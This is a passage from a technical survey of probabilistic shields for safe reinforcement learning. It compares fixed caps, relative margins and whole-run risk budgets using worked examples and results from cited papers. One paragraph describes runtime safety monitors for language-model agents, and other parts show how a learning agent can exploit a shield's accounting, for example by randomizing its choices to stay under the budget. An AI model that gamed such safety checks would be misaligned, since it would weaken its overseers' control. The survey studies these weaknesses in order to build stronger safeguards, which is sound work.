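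The lookahead also has to match. Jansen and colleagues used 10 steps, the sample code of Pranger and Könighofer uses 15, and Heck and colleagues set no limit. A longer lookahead never lowers the computed risk of an action, so it can only make an absolute threshold stricter. It can make a relative threshold stricter or looser, because V may rise too. In s0 of the three-state example, the direct action has a risk of 0.1 over two steps and 0.19 over three, while the careful action has a risk of 0 over two steps and 0.1 over three. With the longer lookahead, an absolute threshold of 0.15 starts blocking the direct action, while a risk ratio with δ = 0.5 stops blocking it.

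A published value may also be only a starting point. Iterative weakening changes δ during a run, and Könighofer and colleagues mention shields that adjust their threshold to the agent's performance. Comparing such a shield with another requires the range of values it used and the rule for changing them.

Finally, shields differ in whether they apply the threshold to single actions or to random choices between them. Jansen and colleagues apply it to each action, while Heck and colleagues apply it to the average risk of the agent's choice, which may be a random mixture of actions. In s0, with δ = 0.75, the cap is about 0.133, so a shield that checks single actions always blocks the direct one. But an agent that takes the direct action with probability 1/3 and the careful one otherwise has an average risk of 0.13, so the shield of Heck and colleagues allows this choice.

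## The case for an absolute threshold, with a relative rule in reserve

The main argument for an absolute threshold is that anyone can tell how much risk it permits just by reading it. With a relative threshold, one must first compute the minimum risk V(s) in the given state. The main difficulty with an absolute threshold is that an agent can reach a state where no action meets it. Several shields therefore combine an absolute threshold with a fallback for those states, and in the most recent ones the fallback is a relative rule.

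### A tolerance that people can read

*Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues, 2019) describes a shield with a fixed cap for self-driving cars. The designer writes the requirement as a logical formula, such as "a collision never occurs", and sets a threshold on the probability that the formula holds. With a threshold of 0.99, the shield allows an action only if the car can still avoid a collision with probability above 0.99, which amounts to a cap of λ = 0.01 on the probability of a collision. Bouton and colleagues note that such formulas can express specifications from regulators and government agencies, and interpret the threshold as an acceptable level of risk.

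A relative margin can't do this. An additive margin of ε = 0.05 permits a risk of 0.05 where the agent could be perfectly safe and 0.45 where V is 0.4. A regulator who approves the margin approves both risks without knowing which one will apply.

A fixed cap also means the same thing in every state. If the shield allows an action under a cap λ, the agent can still keep the probability of a violation at or below λ by acting as safely as possible from then on. This guarantee applies to each decision separately, so a series of allowed decisions can add up to a risk above λ.

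An absolute threshold also makes approximation errors easier to handle. Bouton and colleagues compute risks on a grid of positions and speeds, estimate the values in between, and suggest a stricter threshold to make up for the error. If the computed risks are off by at most 0.002, a threshold of 0.008 on the computed risk keeps the true risk at or below 0.01. Under an additive margin, the error can affect both Q(s,a) and V(s), so the designer has to tighten the margin by twice as much.

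Könighofer and colleagues show how changing the cap on risk affects a drone that has to deliver a package past some buildings. In each cell, there is a 5% chance that the wind pushes it off course. Without a shield, the agent learned to take the shortest and narrowest path. With a cap of 0.03 or 0.05 over 20 steps, it still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further away from them. With a cap of 0, it flew around them. Lower caps led to fewer violations during training, and agents with a small nonzero cap learned faster and earned more reward than those with a cap of 0 or no shield. However, the drone had a route with no computed risk, so the experiment provides little evidence about places where danger is unavoidable.

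If a risk of 0.03 is acceptable, the drone may as well use it to earn more reward, even in a state where it could take no risk. One could object to a cap of 0.03 because it allows this, but an additive margin of the same size permits exactly the same risk in such a state.

### An empty list as an alarm

Könighofer and colleagues extend winning regions to probabilistic shields. With a fixed cap, the region consists of all states with at least one allowed action, which are the states where V(s) ≤ λ. If a state has no allowed action, the agent has left the region and no behaviour can bring the risk back within the tolerance. An operator may want to know this to land the drone or take over the controls.

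A relative rule never gives this warning, because it always allows the safest action, whether that action's risk is 0 or 0.9. An engineer could add an alarm to a relative shield by monitoring V(s), which the shield already computes, but the level that triggers the alarm would be an absolute threshold. Getting the warning therefore requires someone to choose a fixed number, but it doesn't require the shield to use that number to block actions.

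Researchers have built alarms of this kind for language-model agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions such as operating a website or a household robot. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that learns from recorded runs how an agent moves between a limited number of abstract states. It then estimates the probability that the run will stay safe and intervenes if this falls below a threshold. In driving tests, the monitor warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead at a threshold that caused no false alarms, and up to 38.66 seconds ahead at stricter ones. In household tasks, prompting the agent again after an alarm reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and preserved 80.4% of the task completion achieved without a monitor. Halting the agent under the strictest settings reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but it also reduced task completion more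 than prompting again did.

ProbGuard uses an absolute threshold, and its model leaves little alternative. The model is a Markov chain whose transition probabilities already include the agent's behaviour, so there is no list of actions and no safest one to compare with. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses a relative condition, but it compares an action with doing nothing rather than with the safest action. It computes how well a situation fits a set of weighted rules taken from policy documents, and allows an action if the resulting probability exceeds the probability without the action by at least ε. A negative ε tolerates a small drop. Chen and colleagues chose a difference because the absolute values are usually unstable, so a fixed threshold could flag many harmless actions. This is a good reason for their system, but it doesn't apply to a cap on Q(s,a), because their probabilities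 measure agreement with rules rather than the chance of a later violation.

### How an agent runs out of allowed actions

A shield with a fixed cap can let an agent reach a state where every action is blocked, because Q(s,a) is an average over the possible next states. Suppose an action leads to a perfectly safe state with probability 0.9 and to one with V = 0.4 with probability 0.1. Its risk is 0.1 · 0.4 = 0.04, so a cap of 0.05 allows it. One time in ten, the agent then reaches a state where every action has a risk of at least 0.4.

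The cap does limit how often this happens. If an action had more than a 1/6 chance of moving to a state with V ≥ 0.3, that alone would raise the average above 0.05, and the shield would block the action. But the limit applies to each step separately, so over a long run the agent may well end up in such a state.

With a short lookahead, an absolute threshold can leave the agent with no allowed action even without an unlucky transition. In the three-state example with a lookahead of two steps, the careful action in s0 has a computed risk of 0, so a cap of 0.05 allows it. That action always leads to s1, where the shield blocks both actions because the careful one has a risk of 0.1 and the direct one 0.19.

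One response is to assume that every state has an action within the cap, as *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) does for its guarantee. The paper states that otherwise no shield exists. The assumption works well in a proof, but a designer can often meet it only by raising the cap until even the most dangerous state has an action within it.

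Another response is to fix an emergency action in advance. Könighofer and colleagues mention braking and landing as examples. A fixed action requires no calculation, but the designer has to know that it is suitable wherever the list may be empty. Braking hard, for example, is probably right when a pedestrian is ahead but wrong on a railway crossing.

### The safest action as a fallback

Bouton and colleagues have the agent take the safest action when no action meets the cap. They tested this on a car turning left at a junction without traffic lights, where another car and a pedestrian may cross its path. The turning car can brake hard, brake moderately, keep its speed or accelerate. Its probability of completing the turn without a collision must be above 0.9999, so λ is 0.0001.

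For the scenario with both a car and a pedestrian, Bouton and colleagues used a shortcut similar to the one Jansen and colleagues used for the ghosts in PAC-MAN. They calculated the allowed actions separately for the other car and for the pedestrian, and let the agent choose only actions on both lists. The lists may have no action in common, for example if the agent has to speed up to avoid one and slow down to avoid the other. The agent then brakes hard, which Bouton and colleagues say is always safe in this scenario.

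The table gives the collision rate and the average number of time steps for the turn, from 10,000 simulations.

| Agent | Pedestrian only | Other car only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among allowed actions | 0.00%, 77.06 steps | 0.00%, 76.28 steps | 0.00%, 87.30 steps |
| Hand-written driving rules | 0.05%, 41.83 steps | 2.18%, 26.62 steps | 3.62%, 42.05 steps |
| Learning agent without shield | 0.63%, 22.71 steps | 0.20%, 14.80 steps | 0.96%, 22.16 steps |
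| Learning agent with shield | 0.00%, 17.24 steps | 0.00%, 22.44 steps | 0.00%, 28.47 steps |

The random agent is the most informative because it chooses actions without regard to safety, so its record is due entirely to the shield. But 10,000 runs are too few to confirm the tolerance. If the true collision rate were one in 10,000, there would be a 37% chance of no collisions in that many runs. Bouton and colleagues acknowledge that more simulations might produce collisions. The results also don't separate the effect of the cap from that of the fallback.

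Without a shield, the designer has to control safety through the penalty for a collision, which is much harder to interpret than a probability. With a reward of 1 for completing the turn, a penalty of 5 made the car stay where it was. A penalty of 1.5 produced the safest agent that was no slower than the random one.

Bouton and colleagues describe the 2018 shield of Jansen and colleagues as similar to their own. They contrast the two on lookahead, which is unlimited in Bouton's method, and on the range of specifications, but not on the choice between a relative and an absolute threshold.

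*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2019) applies the same fallback to busier junctions. Its shield considers every combination of one car, one pedestrian and one obstacle, and scores each action by its lowest probability of success across them. If no action meets the threshold, the controlled car takes the action with the highest score, so the shield needs no special rule about braking.

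There is a good argument for giving the agent no choice in an emergency. Bouton and colleagues point out that a shielded agent avoids part of the state space during training, so its estimates of future reward there are inaccurate. This does no harm if the shield chooses the action in those states, but an agent that is allowed to choose has to rely on its estimates where it has the least experience.

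### The two-part rule

The argument on the other side is that the safest action may be only marginally safer than one that also gets the job done. Galesloot and colleagues therefore add a fallback for use in practice, and Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make it part of the definition of their shield. In terms of action risk, the rule is:

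- Allow every action a with Q(s,a) ≤ θ.
- If there is no such action, allow every action a with Q(s,a) ≤ V(s) + κ.

Suppose a state has three actions with risks of 0.30, 0.305 and 0.40, and the designer has set the absolute threshold θ to 0.05 and the additive margin κ to 0.01, the default values of Brorholt and colleagues. No action meets the threshold, so the shield adds the margin to the minimum risk, which gives an effective threshold of 0.31. The agent may choose either of the first two actions, but the third remains blocked. With the absolute threshold alone, the agent would have no allowed action, and with the fallback of Bouton and colleagues it would have to take the first.

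The relative threshold works better as a rule for emergencies than on its own. The additive margin then applies only where V exceeds θ, and the cap covers the states with tiny risks, where such a margin can be far too loose. A risk ratio would also be usable in emergencies, since V can't be 0 there, but it would permit the largest increases in risk where V is already highest.

The shield can also still raise an alarm, because it can report every switch to the margin. But the cap becomes harder to interpret. A regulator who sees θ = 0.05 might take it for a ceiling, yet the shield has just allowed an action with a risk of 0.305. Judging such a shield requires knowing θ, κ and how often the shield uses the margin, which can be often. In the experiments of Brorholt and colleagues, shields that estimated risk cautiously relied mainly on the margin until they had data from the first 1,000 episodes.

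Choosing κ deserves as much care as choosing θ. Galesloot and colleagues used θ = 0.2 with a κ of 0.02 or 0.05 in small test problems, and set both to 0.01 in a larger maze based on PAC-MAN. For one problem, in which a boat has to stay close to a waterfall without going over it, they list κ as 0.05 in one place and 0.5 in another. In a state with V = 0.3, a κ of 0.05 gives an effective cap of 0.35, while a κ of 0.5 gives a cap of 0.8.

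### The jump at the switch

The rule isn't smooth where its two parts meet. The table shows the effective cap for θ = 0.05 and κ = 0.01, and how far that cap is above the minimum risk.

| Minimum risk V | Effective cap | Room above the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.051 | 0.061 | 0.01 |
| 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.01 |

As V rises towards θ, the shield allows fewer actions, until only the safest remain. Once V passes θ, it allows more again. Suppose two actions have risks of 0.050 and 0.058, and the shield allows only the first. If the wind picks up and adds 0.001 to both risks, the first action also exceeds the cap, and the margin then allows both. The agent has gained an option because its situation has become worse. If the second action earns a high reward, a learning agent could start moving into slightly more dangerous states to make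 that action available, as long as the shield permits the moves that lead there.

Setting κ to 0 removes the jump, but it also removes the choice the margin was meant to provide. A designer could instead allow any action that passes either the cap or the margin test. The effective cap is then the larger of θ and V + κ, which rises without a jump. However, this shield permits risks of up to 0.06 in states where the agent could have stayed within 0.05.

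A third solution is to phase in the margin above the minimum by setting it to the smaller of V − θ and κ. In the windy state, the effective cap would be 0.052, and the shield would still block the action with a risk of 0.059. In the state with risks of 0.30, 0.305 and 0.40, the agent would still have the same two actions.

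## The case for limiting the risk of a whole run

The shield applies both relative and absolute thresholds to one state at a time, which some researchers regard as the real mistake. The owner of a drone cares about the probability that it crashes at some point during the flight, and no rule for single decisions controls that probability directly. These researchers think the designer should set a run limit ν, the highest acceptable probability of a violation over the whole run, and the shield should track how much of that limit the agent has used.

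### The same failure under three thresholds

In both s0 and s1 of the three-state example, the minimum risk is 0.1 and the direct action has a risk of 0.19. A risk ratio with δ = 0.5 caps an action's risk at 0.2 in both states, an additive margin of ε = 0.09 caps it at 0.19, and an absolute threshold of λ = 0.2 caps it at 0.2. None of these caps exceeds a run limit of 0.2, but all three allow the agent to take the direct action both times, which brings its whole-run risk to 0.271.

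A stricter setting doesn't solve the problem. The two states have the same risks, so a rule with one setting for all states allows the direct action either in both, for a whole-run risk of 0.271, or in neither, for a risk of 0.1. The run limit allows only one direct choice, in either state, which brings the risk to 0.19. A designer could make the threshold stricter in s1 only, but the shield would then also block an agent that was careful in s0 and could safely go direct in s1. Whether the direct action is acceptable in s1 depends on what the agent did in s0, and the current state doesn't contain that information.

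The gap widens in longer runs. With ten such choices in a row instead of two, an agent that always goes direct has a whole-run risk of 0.686, and all three thresholds still allow every step. Designers of local shields know about this limitation. Brorholt and colleagues note that their shield is memoryless, which keeps the computation tractable but means the shield ignores the risk the agent has accumulated.

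Remembering past actions is not enough if the agent chooses at random. Suppose the agent tosses a coin in s0 and takes the direct action on heads and the careful action on tails. Its whole-run risk is an average over both outcomes, so even when the coin lands on tails, that risk includes the runs with heads. Heck and colleagues therefore let a shield use the full history, which contains the states, the actions and the probabilities with which the agent chose them. In the three-state example, one of their shields forces the agent to take the careful action in s1 if it gave the direct action a nonzero probability in s0.

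### Why no shield can have both strong guarantees

Call a policy safe if its whole-run risk is at most ν. Ideally, a shield would have two properties:

- Strong safety: whatever policy the agent follows, the shielded agent's whole-run risk is at most ν.
- Strong permissiveness: if the agent's policy is already safe, the shield never changes any of its choices.

The classical shield has both properties when ν = 0. But Heck and colleagues prove that for every run limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model on which no shield has both, even with unlimited memory and computation.

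For ν = 0.5, the model has five states. From the initial state, the agent moves to "left" or "right" with probability 0.5 each. In both places it can stop, which ends the run safely, or crash, which leads to the bad state. Consider three agents:

| Agent | Choice in left | Choice in right | Whole-run risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | crash | stop | 0.5 |
| B | stop | crash | 0.5 |
| C | crash | crash | 1 |

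Agents A and B are safe, so a shield with strong permissiveness must let A crash in left and B crash in right. Agent C's history is identical to A's when it reaches left and to B's when it reaches right, so the shield lets it crash in either case. The shield therefore never interferes with agent C, whose whole-run risk is 1, so it lacks strong safety.

For other limits, only the first step needs to change. With ν = 0.1, for instance, the agent could move to left and right with probability 0.05 each, straight to the bad state with probability 0.05, and otherwise to a safe end. Crashing in one place then gives a risk of exactly 0.1, and crashing in both gives 0.15.

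The proof works because whole-run risk depends on everything a policy might do, while the shield observes only one run. When ν = 0 this doesn't matter, since a single possible path to the bad state makes a policy unsafe whatever it does elsewhere. The theorem applies to every kind of threshold, so it doesn't favour one over another. But it means a designer who insists on a guaranteed limit on whole-run risk must accept that the shield will sometimes interfere with a safe agent.

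Heck and colleagues also define weaker properties, which concern only the choices along one path. A shield has weak safety if, on every path, some safe policy would have made the same choices as the shielded agent. It has weak permissiveness if it changes a choice only when some unsafe policy would have made the same choices up to and including that one. Weak safety guarantees little. Agent C is certain to crash, but it meets the condition on both of its paths because one matches agent A and the other matches agent B.

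The risk-ratio rule can fail even the weak versions. This is Lemma 5 of the paper, which covers every δ and ν strictly between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5 and ν = 0.2, the two counterexamples are as follows:

- The agent chooses once, between an action with a risk of 0.2 and one with a risk of about 0.283. The effective cap is 0.4, so the shield allows both. If the agent takes the riskier action, it exceeds the run limit with its first decision, and no later caution can make up for that. The shield lacks weak safety.
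- The agent chooses once, between an action with no risk and one with a risk of 0.2. No policy can exceed the run limit, so a shield with weak permissiveness would have to allow both. The effective cap is 0, however, so the shield blocks the second action.

The lemma covers only the risk ratio, but the three-state example shows that an additive margin and a fixed cap can also lack weak safety. Both allow two direct choices, and any policy that makes those two choices has a whole-run risk of at least 0.271.

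### Keeping a running total

An agent's whole-run risk is the minimum risk V(s0) plus whatever its own choices add. In a state s, a choice with risk Q adds Q − V(s), but only in runs that get that far, so its contribution is this difference multiplied by the probability of the history leading up to it. Heck and colleagues call the sum of these contributions along the observed path the incurred risk:

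R = Σ Pr(hₖ) · (Q(sₖ,dₖ) − V(sₖ)), summed over all choices so far, including the one the agent is proposing

Here hₖ is the history before choice k, and Pr(hₖ) is its probability given the choices the agent made in it. Q(sₖ,dₖ) is the risk of the agent's choice dₖ, averaged over the actions if the agent picks at random. An additive margin limits each difference Q − V separately, whereas incurred risk adds up these differences.

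The optimistic shield allows a choice if R is at most ν − V(s0). Otherwise, it restricts the agent to the safest actions. In the three-state example with ν = 0.2, the budget is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. An agent that wants to go direct twice has the following account:

| Proposed choice | Probability of history | Q − V | Contribution | Total R | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| direct in s0 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | allow |
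| direct in s1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.081 | 0.171 | block |

The shield makes the agent take the careful action in s1, which adds no risk, and the whole-run risk is 0.19. If the agent instead takes the careful action in s0, R is still 0 when it reaches s1, and the shield allows the direct action there.

The same rule can be written as an effective cap equal to V(s) plus a margin, where the margin is the unused budget divided by the probability of the history. In s1, the cap is 0.2 after a careful choice and about 0.111 (0.1 + 0.01/0.9) after a direct one. The optimistic shield is therefore a relative rule whose margin depends on what the agent has already done.

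This shield has strong permissiveness because contributions are never negative. The total along one path can't exceed the total over all paths, so a safe agent never runs out of budget. But the shield has only weak safety, because it counts only the observed path and assumes the agent made the safest choices everywhere else. Heck and colleagues compare this to presuming the agent innocent until proven guilty.

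An agent can exploit this by randomizing its first choice. Suppose it goes direct in s0 with probability 0.5 and always goes direct in s1. The first choice adds 0.045 to R. If the agent took the careful action in s0, the history before the second choice has probability 0.5, and going direct brings R to 0.045 + 0.5 · 0.09 = 0.09. If it went direct in s0, the history has probability 0.45, and R becomes 0.045 + 0.45 · 0.09 = 0.0855. Both totals are within the budget of 0.1, so the shield never intervenes, but the whole-run risk is 0.2305.

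The pessimistic shield makes the opposite assumption, that the agent behaves as dangerously as possible wherever the shield hasn't observed it. It uses the maximum risk, the probability of a violation if every later choice is the worst one, which is 0.271 in s0, 0.19 in s1 and 0.1 in s2. To bring the risk in s0 down to 0.2, the agent first has to reduce it by 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071. Going direct in s0 doesn't reduce it, so the shield makes the agent be careful there, which reduces it by 0.081. That is enough for the shield to let the agent go direct in s1. The whole-run risk is again 0.19, but the agent gets its one direct choice in s1 rather than s0.

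The pessimistic shield is strongly safe but not very permissive. It blocks the coin toss in s0, which lowers the risk by only 0.0405, even though an agent that tosses the coin and is then careful in s1 has a whole-run risk of just 0.145. In models where chance leads to many different states, each history has a low probability, so caution on any one path lowers the risk very little. In the experiments, the pessimistic shield permitted the same actions as the classical one.

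### Saturated shields

Some shields between these extremes have strong safety but would lose it if they allowed any additional policy. Heck and colleagues call these shields saturated. In the five-state model with ν = 0.5, one saturated shield lets the agent crash in left but never in right, and another does the reverse. A third lets it crash in left with probability up to 0.3 and in right with probability up to 0.7. None of these is more permissive than the others, because each allows policies that the others block. The run limit doesn't determine how much risk to allow in each state, so the designer has to decide.

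A saturated shield exists for every model and every run limit that some policy can meet, but the general proof gives no way to find one. Heck and colleagues instead bring a shield closer to saturation step by step, starting with one that allows only the safest actions. They then take pairs of a history and a proposed choice, for example from log files. For each pair, they compute the highest whole-run risk of any policy the shield would allow if it also allowed that choice. If this risk is at most ν, they permanently add the choice to the shield. Otherwise, the shield keeps blocking it.

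Suppose ν = 0.2 in the three-state example and the log starts with the direct action in s0. Allowing it gives a highest risk of 0.19, so the shield includes it. Going direct in s1 after going direct in s0 would raise the highest risk to 0.271, so the shield excludes it. Going direct in s1 after being careful in s0 leaves the highest risk at 0.19, so the shield includes it. The resulting shield allows a direct choice in s0 or s1, but not both. The order of the log can matter. In the five-state model, the first crash in the log uses the whole risk budget, even if the other would have been more useful.

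The online version starts without a log. During the first run, the agent may take only the safest actions, and the shield records what the agent proposes. After each run, the shield adds to the allowed actions the proposals that keep the highest risk within the limit. The agent therefore can't make a new risky choice until at least the run after it first proposes it.

Heck and colleagues show that updating the shield immediately, so that an acceptable choice goes through at once, breaks the guarantee. The five-state model again provides the counterexample. If agent C reaches left in its first run, crashing there passes the test because the shield doesn't yet allow crashing in right. If it reaches right instead, crashing there passes for the same reason. The shield is safe after either update, but the agent crashes in its first run whichever way it goes. Updating between runs avoids this because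 the choices the shield allows are fixed before the agent randomly reaches left or right.

### Letting the agent divide up its own budget

In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) instead have the agent pass the shield the amount of risk it plans to take later. They aim to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose whole-run risk is at most ν, and to stay within that limit throughout learning. They assume that the designer knows the safety dynamics, meaning all the transition probabilities that affect safety.

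The method first computes an upper bound β(s) on the minimum risk V(s) for every state, using a sound procedure such as interval iteration. It then adds a number q to the state, the "safety level", which is the highest probability of a violation that the agent may still run from that point on. At the start, q is ν. At each step, the agent chooses an action, or a random mixture of actions, and also assigns a level α(s′) to every possible next state s′. The shield imposes two conditions:

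- The average of α(s′), weighted by the probability of each next state, is at most q.
- For every next state, α(s′) is at least β(s′).

After the transition, q becomes the level of the state the agent reached. The first condition prevents the agent from creating extra risk budget, and the second prevents it from choosing a level of safety that it could not achieve.

The main theorem is that any policy that meets these conditions, and bases its choices on the current state and level, has a whole-run risk of at most ν. This is because the expected level starts at ν and never rises from one step to the next. A bad state has a level of 1, so the probability of being in one can't exceed the expected level. The theorem covers every policy the agent tries while learning, so the limit applies from the first training run.

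A second theorem shows that if β is exactly V, the best policy under the shield earns as much reward as the best policy within the run limit. If β only approximates V, the loss in reward shrinks to zero as β approaches V, provided that at least one policy has a risk strictly below the limit.

In the three-state example with ν = 0.2, an agent that goes direct in s0 has to satisfy 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · α(s1) ≤ 0.2, so α(s1) can be at most about 0.111. The direct action in s1 needs a level of 0.19, so the agent can choose it with a probability of at most about 12%. After the coin toss in s0, α(s1) can be at most about 0.158, which also rules out always going direct in s1. The agent that got past the optimistic shield with a risk of 0.2305 therefore has to keep its risk within 0.2.

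In a follow-up paper, *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) extend the budget to models with uncertain transition probabilities and prove that their shield allows every safe policy and no unsafe one. This is compatible with the impossibility theorem because their shield receives more information. In the five-state model, the agent has to assign levels to left and right before reaching either, and their average can't exceed 0.5. Agent A assigns 1 to left and 0 to right, and agent B does the opposite. Agent C would need to assign 1 to both, which the shield rejects. The shield of Heck and colleagues receives no information about what the agent would have done in the other place, and their proof relies on this.

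The disadvantage is that the agent has to produce these levels, so a designer can't simply put the shield in front of an existing agent that only proposes actions. Learning may also take longer, because the levels enlarge both the state space and the set of choices.

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall tested the method in six environments with run limits between 0.001 and 0.05. One was a version of PAC-MAN with a single ghost, up to 1,000 steps per episode and more than 100,000 states even without the coins. The shielded agent stayed within the limit in every environment, during and after training. In most of them, it learned slightly more slowly than the same algorithm without a shield. It learned much more slowly in two environments where the shortest route to the goal led through lava and the agent had to find a safer one. Two standard algorithms for learning under constraints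 also learned to respect the limit, but earned much less reward. The experiments included no other shield, so they don't show whether the run limit reduces reward compared with a relative threshold, or by how much.

Another follow-up, *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025), drops the assumption that the designer knows the safety dynamics. It replaces β with an estimate that the agent learns from experience, and it limits the expected discounted cost of a run rather than the probability of a violation. During training, the agent may exceed this limit by an amount that depends on the error in the estimate. The proof that the best policy remains available covers only deterministic environments.

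### Memory, data and delays

The optimistic and pessimistic shields need few resources to run. They depend on the whole history, but in practice they only have to track a running total and the probability of the path so far. Achieving strong safety without extreme caution takes more resources, because a constructed shield has to store the histories and choices it has allowed. In Heck and colleagues' smaller drone model, with 1,859 states, the online shield needed about 432 MB of memory and handled about 700 decisions per second, while the classical shield needed 1.7 MB and handled 2,700. Memory use depends less on model size than on how many different histories occur, and a model with 87,000 states needed only 99 MB.

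Longer runs slow the online shield further. In the smaller drone model, increasing the length from 10 to 200 steps reduced the shield's speed from about 2,200 to 300 decisions per second. That is still fast enough for many robots, but all the runs in the main experiments were only 50 steps long.

The shields also need data, because reaching a familiar state by a new path creates a new history. Heck and colleagues built their offline shields from a million steps of each agent's behaviour, but in most cases about 40,000 steps were enough to bring the share of allowed choices close to its final value. A memoryless version, which decides by the current state alone, needs less data and can need far less memory (26.5 MB rather than 391 MB in the battery model). But it can't express a rule such as "one direct choice, in either state", so it has to rule out one of the two options in the three-state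 example.

Blocking first attempts may be a bigger problem for an agent that is still learning. The experiments used agents with fixed policies, which always propose the same choices after the same history. A learning agent changes its probabilities from run to run, so many of its proposals will be new to the shield. Heck and colleagues reduce the problem by also allowing any mixture of choices that the shield already allows after the same history. Their experiments don't show how well this works during training.

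### Where a run limit is too loose

A run limit also does little to restrain the agent in unlikely states, a weakness that thresholds on single decisions avoid. Suppose a drone could complete its flight without any risk, the run limit is 0.1, and there is a 5% chance that the wind carries the drone over a schoolyard. Even a deliberate crash there would add at most 0.05 to the whole-run risk, so the optimistic shield allows it if the drone has taken no other risks. An agent using the method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues could likewise assign the schoolyard a level of 1. Once the drone is over the schoolyard, though, the low chance of that wind no longer protects the people below. An absolute threshold of 0.1 would block the crash, and so would an additive margin of 0.1 as long as the drone can still get away safely.

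The effect of the limit also depends on what counts as a run. With ν = 0.01, a thousand training runs may still contain about ten violations, because the limit applies to each run separately. Small permitted risks therefore add up over many runs, just as they do over many steps. Treating all of training as a single run would avoid this, but the limit might then be impossible to meet. If V(s0) exceeds ν, no policy meets the limit and the methods in this family offer no guarantee. A relative threshold still ranks the actions in that case.

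A designer can combine the two approaches by first applying a relative threshold to each decision, then passing the result to a shield with strong safety, such as the online one. The second shield keeps the whole-run risk within ν regardless of the choices passed to it. If it changes a choice, it substitutes the safest actions, which always pass the relative threshold. The drone must then respect the run limit and is not free to crash over the schoolyard.

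## What a relative threshold guarantees

A relative threshold guarantees three things. First, the agent can always act as safely as the model permits, because the shield never removes a safest action. Second, every allowed action is nearly as safe as the safest one in the same state, provided the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. Third, the whole-run risk has an upper bound, which grows with the number of choices the agent makes. However, the threshold does not keep this risk within a run limit, and in long runs the upper bound often exceeds 1, which makes it uninformative.

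### Bounding the risk of a run

The bound follows from the definitions of V and Q. If an agent that reaches a bad state stays there, V remains 1 after a violation and is at least 0 otherwise. The probability of a violation within T choices is therefore at most the expected value of V after T choices.

This expected value starts at V(s0). If the agent takes action a in state s, the expected V of the next state is Q(s,a), by the definition of Q. Under an additive margin, Q(s,a) is at most V(s) + ε, so each choice raises the expected value by at most ε. Under the risk-ratio rule, each choice multiplies it by at most 1/δ. For the safety-ratio rule, the same argument applies to 1 − V, which is 0 after a violation and at most 1 otherwise. Each choice multiplies the expected value of 1 − V by at least ρ. After T choices, this gives:

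| Rule | Bound |
|---|---|
| Additive margin | probability of a violation ≤ V(s0) + T · ε |
| Risk ratio | probability of a violation ≤ V(s0) / δᵀ |
| Safety ratio | probability of no violation ≥ ρᵀ · (1 − V(s0)) |

The bounds hold for every policy, including history-dependent and randomized ones, because the argument applies to each allowed choice separately. A safest action leaves the expected V unchanged, so only choices of other actions count toward T. If the agent makes at most T such choices, the bounds cover the whole run, however long it lasts.

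In the three-state example, an agent that goes direct twice has a whole-run risk of 0.271. The bounds compare with this as follows:

| Rule | Setting | Bound on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Additive margin | ε = 0.09 | 0.1 + 2 · 0.09 = 0.28 |
| Risk ratio | δ = 0.5 | 0.1 / 0.25 = 0.4 |
| Safety ratio | ρ = 0.9 | 1 − 0.81 · 0.9 = 0.271 |

The additive bound is slightly too high because it counts the second margin in full, although one run in ten ends before the second choice. The risk-ratio bound is much too high because it doubles all of the expected V, and after the first direct choice more than half of that comes from runs that have already failed. The safety-ratio bound is exact because each direct choice multiplies the chance of staying safe by exactly 0.9.

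If V(s0) = 0, the risk-ratio bound is 0 for any number of choices. This agrees with Heck and colleagues' finding that the risk-ratio shield then behaves like the classical one. But if V(s0) is even slightly above 0, the guarantee disappears quickly. With V(s0) = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 0.5, the bound exceeds 1 after 20 choices, so it no longer limits the risk.

A designer can also use the bounds in reverse, to find a margin that guarantees a run limit. Suppose V(s0) is 0.01 and ν is 0.05:

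| Risky choices T | Largest ε | Smallest δ | Smallest ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.8514 | 0.9959 |
| 100 | 0.0004 | 0.9841 | 0.9996 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.9984 | 0.99996 |

With 100 risky choices, the risk-ratio rule can allow only actions at most 1.6% riskier than the safest one, which leaves the agent little freedom.

### How close an agent can get to the bounds

Two simple examples show that an agent can come close to the bounds or reach them.

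In the first, an agent takes 100 steps. At each step it can choose a slow action with no risk or a fast one with a 0.01 chance of a violation. V is 0 in every state before a violation, so an additive margin of 0.01 always allows the fast action. An agent that always takes it has a whole-run risk of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%, all of which it could have avoided. The additive bound on this risk is 100%. A safety ratio of 0.99 also allows every fast action, but its bound equals the actual risk of 63.4%. A fixed cap of 0.01 does no better than these two rules.

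In the second example, a drone flies away from its only landing pad, and each cell adds one percentage point to the chance that it can't get back. In cell 30, turning back carries a risk of 0.30 and flying on a risk of 0.31. An additive margin of 0.01 allows the drone to fly on in every cell. After 100 choices it reaches cell 100, where a crash is certain. The additive bound is also 1, so no smaller bound could hold for all models.

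The additive margin fails here because V depends only on the current state. Once the drone has flown to cell 30, the risk of 0.30 counts as unavoidable, even though the drone's choices created it. A fixed cap of 0.05 would stop the drone in cell 5 and keep its risk over the whole run at 0.05. A fixed cap therefore prevents this kind of gradual drift, but it doesn't prevent an agent from taking many separate small risks.

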